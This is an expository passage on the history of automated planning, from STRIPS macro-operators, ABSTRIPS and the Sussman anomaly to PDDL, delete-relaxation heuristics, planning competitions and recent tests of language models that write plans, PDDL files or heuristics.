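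STRIPS can use part of a MACROP as well as the whole. One stored plan took the robot into a room, had it push two boxes together there, and then took it into a third room. When a later task required only getting the robot into a third room, STRIPS dropped the steps for reaching and pushing the boxes, because no remaining step depended on their effects. The door to the third room was closed, so STRIPS added a step to open it.

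MACROPs could greatly reduce search. Pushing three boxes together took 51 search nodes without them and 9 with them. In another series of eight problems, the last plan used 19 operators to fetch three boxes from three rooms and push them together. It contained the seven earlier plans, so STRIPS kept only that one.

Fikes and colleagues warned that a system that learns plans must also forget some, or risk being "swamped" by them. They suggested dropping plans that the system seldom used, but did not try this. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, described a program called MORRIS that instead limited what it saved. It kept a fragment of a plan only if the fragment came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem.

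Researchers came to call this the utility problem, which *COMPOSER*, a paper on one proposed solution, defines as a trade-off between the benefit of learned knowledge and the work of finding and applying it. Knoblock explains in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* that macros can make a search shallower but also add to the choices at each step. If a planner has ten choices per step and needs six steps, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences. Adding ten macros raises the choices to twenty per step. If the macros cut the plan to three steps, there are 20³, or 8,000, sequences. If they do not fit the task, the planner still needs six steps, and there are 20⁶, or 64 million.

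Recent results on macros are mixed. Muppasani (2023), in *A Planning Ontology to Represent and Exploit Planning Knowledge for Performance Efficiency*, found that macros helped in most of the domains tested but made the planner search more in one, driverlog. Bora and Ugur (2026), in *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning*, built macros for robots from pairs of actions in which the first produces a condition that the second uses up. Their method, which also removes unused predicates, made planning up to about 4.6 times faster and solved a long cooking task for which the comparison method found no plan, even without a time limit.

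### Leaving details until later

Another drawback of long MACROPs was that their preconditions could contain so many facts that the theorem prover was unlikely to prove them all. In 1972 Fikes and colleagues suggested planning first with only the main preconditions. For example, when planning a route through several doors, the planner could at first ignore whether they were open, because the robot could open them when it got there.

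Earl Sacerdoti, who also worked on the Shakey project, built ABSTRIPS, a version of STRIPS that plans in this way (Sacerdoti, *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, 1974). ABSTRIPS gives each part of a precondition a number, called its criticality, and considers the parts with the highest numbers first.

Sacerdoti's example is an operator for turning on a lamp. The object must be a lamp, the robot must be in the same room, the lamp must be plugged in, and the robot must be next to it. The user supplies a rough ranking of the predicates, and ABSTRIPS uses it to work out the criticalities. Conditions that no operator can change, such as the object being a lamp, get the highest value. For each of the others, the program assumes that the higher-ranked conditions hold and looks for a short plan to achieve it. Getting into the right room may take a long route through other rooms, so that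 condition gets the next-highest value. Once in the room, the robot can plug the lamp in and move next to it in a few steps, so these conditions are details and keep the lower values that follow from the user's ranking.

ABSTRIPS begins with a high threshold and ignores the parts of each precondition that fall below it. The add and delete lists do not change. The program completes a plan to the goal at this level before it lowers the threshold. The preconditions of the operators in the plan, now with more parts, become subgoals in turn, and the program inserts whatever steps they need. To reach a lamp in a distant room, for example, it first chooses the route and later works out how to approach each door. If it cannot fill in the details, it returns to a more abstract level and looks for another plan.

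On Sacerdoti's sample problem, STRIPS searched 119 nodes in over 30 minutes, while ABSTRIPS searched 60 nodes in 5 minutes 28 seconds. ABSTRIPS was faster partly because it searched half as many nodes and partly because it spent only about five and a half seconds on each, compared with more than fifteen for STRIPS, presumably because shorter preconditions are easier to prove.

Sacerdoti also used the five problems on which Fikes and colleagues had tested MACROPs. The times are in minutes and seconds.

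| Problem | STRIPS | STRIPS with MACROPs | ABSTRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then go next door | 1:40 | 1:40 | 1:54 |
| 2. The same with other boxes, starting in another room | 5:44 | 2:06 | 2:55 |
| 3. Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 4:34 | 5:18 | 2:24 |
| 4. Go next door and push three boxes together | 9:47 | 3:00 | 2:30 |
| 5. Go through a closed door to a fourth room and push together two pairs of boxes | unsolved after 20:00 | 5:49 | 6:41 |

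ABSTRIPS was slower than plain STRIPS only on the easiest problem, and it solved the fifth without drawing on the earlier ones. STRIPS with MACROPs depended on the order of the problems, because it solved problem 5 by joining the plans it had stored from problems 3 and 4. It would have done worse if that problem had come first. However, the times for ABSTRIPS leave out about five minutes spent computing criticalities. With that time included, it took about 21 minutes for the series, against 18 for STRIPS with MACROPs, although it has to compute the criticalities only once for a domain.

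The table may also slightly understate the benefit of MACROPs. Sacerdoti's times for plain STRIPS are 20% to 30% shorter than the 1972 times, but his MACROP times for problems 3, 4 and 5 match the 1972 figures to the second. This suggests that he reran one set and copied part of the other. On problem 3, MACROPs appear to slow STRIPS down, from 4:34 to 5:18, whereas in the 1972 figures they sped it up slightly, from 5:52 to 5:18.

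### When the details interact

ABSTRIPS classifies a condition as a detail if it finds a short plan to achieve it on its own. Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, reconstructed the method and found that it assumes the details are independent of one another. When they are not, the method can make planning slower than it would be without abstraction.

Knoblock's later article gives an example from SRI's robot domain. The task is to put two boxes in particular rooms, close two doors and finish with the robot in a certain room. At an abstract level, ABSTRIPS ignores the requirement that a door be open before the robot can go through it. In the resulting plan, the robot puts a box in a room, closes the door and then leaves through the closed door. When ABSTRIPS fills in the details, it adds a step that opens the door, which undoes one of the goals. It must then close the door again or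 go back and look for another plan.

To measure the effect, Knoblock ran this problem on a later planner called Prodigy, with and without the abstraction levels that ABSTRIPS produces. Without them, Prodigy took 14.5 seconds and searched 259 nodes. With them, it took 83.0 seconds and searched 1,631 nodes, though its plan was shorter, at 19 steps instead of 25. Over 200 randomly generated problems, the abstraction levels again led to slower planning but shorter plans. Knoblock notes that the comparison is not completely fair. Prodigy searched depth-first, whereas STRIPS chose the most promising node each time and would probably have lost less time on a bad abstract plan.

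Knoblock's own program, ALPINE, chooses the levels so that filling in the details never undoes what a more abstract plan has achieved. In the robot example, it puts the robot's position and the state of the doors on the same level, so it detects the conflict immediately. It found a 19-step plan in 10.2 seconds. But an abstract plan may still be impossible to complete, and ALPINE cannot divide some domains into levels. In the blocks world, where the task is to build stacks of blocks, every condition appears to affect every other, so ALPINE puts them all on one level.

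## Later planners and the PDDL language, 1973–2026

The blocks world, which ALPINE could not divide into levels, also exposes a weakness in how STRIPS searched. In a problem that Gerald Sussman described in 1973, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to put A on B and B on C. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

### The Sussman anomaly

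Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. A planner that finishes one goal before starting the other cannot find this plan. If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again to move B onto C, which undoes the first goal, and put A back afterward, for a total of five moves. Starting with B on C takes seven moves, because C is still on A and the planner has to remove both blocks before it can put A on B.

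Once C was on the table, the planner should have left the first goal unfinished and moved B. STRIPS could not interrupt a goal this way, because it applied an operator as soon as it could prove the precondition, and moving C made the precondition for moving A provable.

Partial-order planners avoid the trap by choosing steps without fixing their order. Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) was an early example. These planners record which step supplies each fact that another step needs. A triangle table holds the same information about a finished plan, but a partial-order planner uses it during the search. It orders two steps only when one supplies a fact to the other or would delete a fact that the other needs.

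| Step | Facts needed | Fact supplied for another step | Fact deleted that another step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C to the table | C is clear | A is clear | none |
| Move B onto C | B and C are clear | none | C is clear |
| Move A onto B | A and B are clear | none | B is clear |

At the start, B and C are clear and A is not. Moving C clears A, so C must move before A. Moving A onto B would cover B, so B must move before A. Moving B onto C would cover C, so C must move before B. The three-move plan must therefore move C first, then B, then A.

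A partially ordered plan does not determine the state of the world partway through, so it is hard to estimate how much work remains. Planners that later overtook this method went back to searching through complete states, with much better estimates than STRIPS had.

### A state as a list of facts

Later planners also dropped the theorem prover. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes planning tasks whose models contain only atomic facts and use the closed-world assumption. In such tasks, a planner can test a precondition by looking up each fact instead of proving it. The model has no general rules, so the rule that doors work in both directions becomes a pair of facts for each door, such as CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) and CONNECTS(D1, R2, R1).

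This made operators quick to apply but left their effects as rigid as in 1971. Edwin Pednault's ADL (Action Description Language), published in 1989, let an operator's effects depend on the state. It can handle Raphael's example, in which box B2 sits on B1 and moves when the robot pushes B1. The push operator gets a further effect: for every object x, if x is on B1, delete x's old position and add the new one. With fixed lists, a single-step push would need a separate operator for every combination of objects that might be on B1, which for ten objects means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, operators. ADL preconditions can also include "or", "not" and statements about all objects.

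### GOTHRU in PDDL

Drew McDermott and colleagues created PDDL for the first International Planning Competition in 1998, so that all the entrants could work from the same problem files. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, credit the language with making the competition possible. Its core is the STRIPS operator, with ADL's additions as options. The operator that takes Shakey through a door looks like this:

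```
(:action gothru
  :parameters (?d ?m ?n)
  :precondition (and (inroom robot ?m)
                     (connects ?d ?m ?n))
  :effect (and (not (inroom robot ?m))
               (inroom robot ?n)))
```

| PDDL | SRI's version |
|---|---|
| `:parameters (?d ?m ?n)` | The parameters of GOTHRU(d, m, n) |
| `:precondition` | The precondition INROOM(ROBOT, m) ∧ CONNECTS(d, m, n) |
| `(not (inroom robot ?m))` in the effect | The delete list, INROOM(ROBOT, $) |
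| `(inroom robot ?n)` in the effect | The add list, INROOM(ROBOT, n) |

Only the deletion differs, because a PDDL action must name the fact it deletes instead of using a pattern. The result is the same here because the precondition requires the robot to be in ?m.

A second file describes the particular problem. For the box-fetching example, with the extra demand that the robot finish in R2, it contains

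```
(:objects box1 d1 d2 r1 r2 r3)
(:init (inroom robot r1) (inroom box1 r2)
       (connects d1 r1 r2) (connects d1 r2 r1)
       (connects d2 r2 r3) (connects d2 r3 r2))
(:goal (and (inroom box1 r1) (inroom robot r2)))
```

The operator file declares the robot as a constant. The 1972 goal was to have at least one box in R1, but the simplest version of PDDL has no existential quantifier, so the goal has to name box1.

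### How hard planning is

Even this narrow language can express very hard problems. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. In a propositional problem, specific objects replace the operators' parameters, so GOTHRU becomes a separate operator for each direction through each door.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. A planning problem with n facts has 2ⁿ possible states, and the shortest plan may visit all of them. Suppose the facts are the digits of a binary number, true for 1 and false for 0. Operator i requires digit i to be 0 and all the lower digits to be 1. It sets digit i to 1 and the lower digits to 0, which adds one to the number. Getting from 000 to 111 takes seven steps. With 20 facts and 20 operators,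 getting from all zeros to all ones takes 1,048,575 steps.

A program can still decide whether a plan exists without storing it. To check whether one state can lead to another within 2ᵏ steps, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way, with a limit of 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. For states of n facts, the checks nest n deep and each level stores only a few states, so the memory needed grows roughly as n².

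"Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be quickly converted into a planning problem, by writing operators that imitate the steps of a program with limited memory. A planner that was fast on every problem would therefore provide a fast method for all of PSPACE, which includes the class NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that there is none. Practical planners rely on many problems being much easier than the worst case.

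### Ignoring the delete lists

Nearly all competitive planners now use heuristic search, as Gestrin and Seipp (2026) note in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*. A heuristic is a quick estimate of the distance from a state to the goal. In greedy best-first search, the planner always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. The planner searches forward from the initial state, an approach Fikes and Nilsson had avoided, but a good heuristic lets it reach the goal without exploring most states.

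Delete relaxation produces an estimate from the operators themselves, by ignoring every delete list. Facts then only accumulate. No step can undo another, and no operator is worth applying twice. In the box-fetching problem above, the relaxed version needs one step fewer than the real one:

| After this step | Real rooms of robot and box | Rooms with deletes ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot R1, box R2 | Robot R1, box R2 |
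| GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | Robot R2, box R2 | Robot R1 and R2, box R2 |
| PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | Robot R1, box R1 | Robot R1 and R2, box R1 and R2 |
| GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | Robot R2, box R1 | Not needed |

In the real problem, the push takes the robot back to R1, so it has to return to R2. In the relaxed problem, the robot still counts as being in R2 after the push, so it doesn't need to return.

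If preconditions and goals contain no negations, a real plan still works without the deletes, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. A planner can easily decide whether any relaxed plan exists by repeatedly applying every applicable operator to the growing set of facts until nothing new appears. But finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, and the planner needs an estimate for every state it considers, so it has to use an approximation.

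HSP (Heuristic Search Planner), which Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner entered in the 1998 competition, adds up the costs of the separate facts in the goal. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact p costs

cost(p) = min [1 + the sum of the costs of o's preconditions],

where the minimum is over all operators o that add p. In the example, INROOM(ROBOT, R2) costs 1, for going through the door. INROOM(BOX1, R1) costs 2, because the push costs 1 and needs the robot in R2, which costs another 1. The estimate is 3. This is the right answer for the wrong reason, since HSP has simply counted the same trip through the door twice. If the goal were to have the robot and the box both in R3, the estimate would be 4, although going to R2 and pushing the box into R3 takes only two steps.

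FF (Fast Forward), which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel entered in the 2000 planning competition, builds a relaxed plan and counts its steps, so it counts the trip once and estimates 2. FF also uses the first steps of the relaxed plan to choose which operators to try first.

Malte Helmert's Fast Downward (2004) changed how states are described by translating PDDL into variables with several possible values. The three facts about which room the robot is in become one variable with the values R1, R2 and R3, and setting it to R2 automatically removes the old room. Variables that an action does not mention keep their values, which is the STRIPS assumption. Fast Downward's first heuristic was based on how variables depend on each other, but the program became a common base for planners that use FF's estimate. One of them, LAMA (2008), combines that estimate with landmarks, which are facts that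 every plan must make true at some point.

The additive estimate can be quite accurate. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared it with the length of the shortest plan in three domains (sets of problems that share the same operators). The mean rank correlation was 0.931, where 1 would mean that the estimate put all the problems in order of shortest plan length. Counting the goal facts not yet true gave 0.802. The test included only problems small enough for an exhaustive search to solve within a tight limit on computation.

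### Twenty-five years of competitions

Lequen and colleagues reran 29 planners from past competitions on one set of problems from 42 domains, giving each planner 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per problem. They used enlarged problems because many of the original ones are too easy for modern planners.

| Planner | Competition year | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | 37 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
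| Fast Downward | 2004 | 379 |
| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, revised | 2011 | 781 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

HSP's low total is probably due more to the program than to its heuristic. When Gestrin and Seipp ran 19 hand-made heuristics inside one modern planner, HSP's additive heuristic solved the most problems, 352 of 720, and FF's solved 350.

Progress has also been uneven. Lequen and colleagues found that System R, a planner from 2000, solved all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where most planners from 2023 solved at most 20. In the 2023 competition, fifteen years after its first version, LAMA beat every entrant in the track that rewards speed and came fourth of 22 in the track that rewards plan quality.

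The rules for the classical tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition allowed much of what ADL had added, including conditional effects and quantifiers (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*). For 2026, the competition set up tracks for numeric planning, where preconditions can also compare quantities such as the amount of fuel in a tank.

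### Language models that write plans

The first tests of language models as planners went badly, though those results are now out of date. Katz, Kokel and colleagues recall in *Planning in the LLM Era* that models found plans only in the simplest cases, when the answer was very similar to the examples in the prompt.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a test on 360 new problems from eight competition domains. Each model received the problem's PDDL files and worked examples from two other domains, and had one attempt. A separate program checked the plan. In the paper's 2026 revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners, and GPT-3.5, from 2022, solved none. The largest problem in the blocks world had 477 blocks.

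Classical planners still need less computation than language models. Katz and colleagues point out that GPT-5 needed vastly more than LAMA to come close to its performance. Changing "inroom" to "xq7" throughout the files also leaves a classical planner's search unchanged, whereas a language model loses whatever it could infer from the word. When Debnath and colleagues renamed the predicates of the blocks world step by step, one model's valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on disguised problems, though it remained competitive with the best planners.

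Recognising that no plan exists is harder for the models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a PDDL description hidden from the models. When models wrote out a whole plan, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step, and one inapplicable action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. They recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of attempts. The four included older and smaller models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so stronger ones may do better.

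The step-by-step result is odd, because a model could have planned everything first and then carried it out. Instead, the models mostly acted without checking the current state, whereas PLANEX checked it after every action. Most of the failed attempts ended when a model tried an action whose preconditions were not met.

### Language models that write PDDL or heuristics

A language model can also write the PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. PDDLCoder (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) starts from an English description and the names of the actions and their basic parameters, and must work out the predicates, preconditions and effects. It writes the files, runs a syntax checker and Fast Downward, and revises the files when something fails. A second model, which does not see the PDDL, checks the resulting plan for steps that make no sense.

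PDDLCoder's plans worked on 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains, compared with at most 74.5% for models that wrote plans directly. Laule and colleagues tested each plan in a simulator that the system could not access. This matters because the operators that the model writes may be wrong. In a task about sorting rings on pegs, models often produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another one. If the PDDL lacks the precondition that the ring must be on top, such a plan is valid according to the PDDL but cannot be carried out.

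It is safer to have the model write only the heuristic. The search still uses only applicable operators and stops only at a goal, so a bad estimate may waste time but cannot produce a wrong plan. Corrêa and colleagues asked models for 25 Python heuristics for each of eight domains, tested them on training problems and kept the best. With DeepSeek R1's heuristics, the planner solved 373 of 720 new problems, compared with 243 using FF's estimate. Generating all 200 of R1's heuristics cost about six dollars.

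The Spanner domain shows how much a heuristic made for a single domain can help. An agent walks down a corridor towards a gate, picks up spanners on the way and tightens nuts at the end. It cannot walk back, and each spanner works only once. FF's estimate ignores deletes, so in its relaxed problem the agent never leaves its earlier positions and never uses up a spanner. The estimate therefore does not account for the danger of walking past one. It solved 30 of the 90 problems, no more than a search with no guidance, while R1's heuristic solved 70. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor, FF's estimate did better, solving 10 problems to 4 for R1's heuristic.

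*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans without any search. In it, a model gradually improves a Python program that writes plans for one domain. Across eight domains, the programs scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, close to the 0.93 scored by leading planners. Gestrin and Seipp note that such programs work only where a simple strategy exists.

Gestrin and Seipp themselves had models write heuristics for any domain. Their system repeatedly prompted a model to rewrite an existing heuristic, tested each new version and kept the promising ones. The best heuristic solved 368 of the 720 problems, 16 more than the additive estimate. It was a variant of FF, although the run had started from a heuristic that gives no guidance. It builds a relaxed plan and adds a penalty whenever two steps change the same variable, which often means that one will undo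 the other. In the box-fetching example, both relaxed steps change the robot's room, so the heuristic penalizes the conflict that ignoring the delete lists had hidden.
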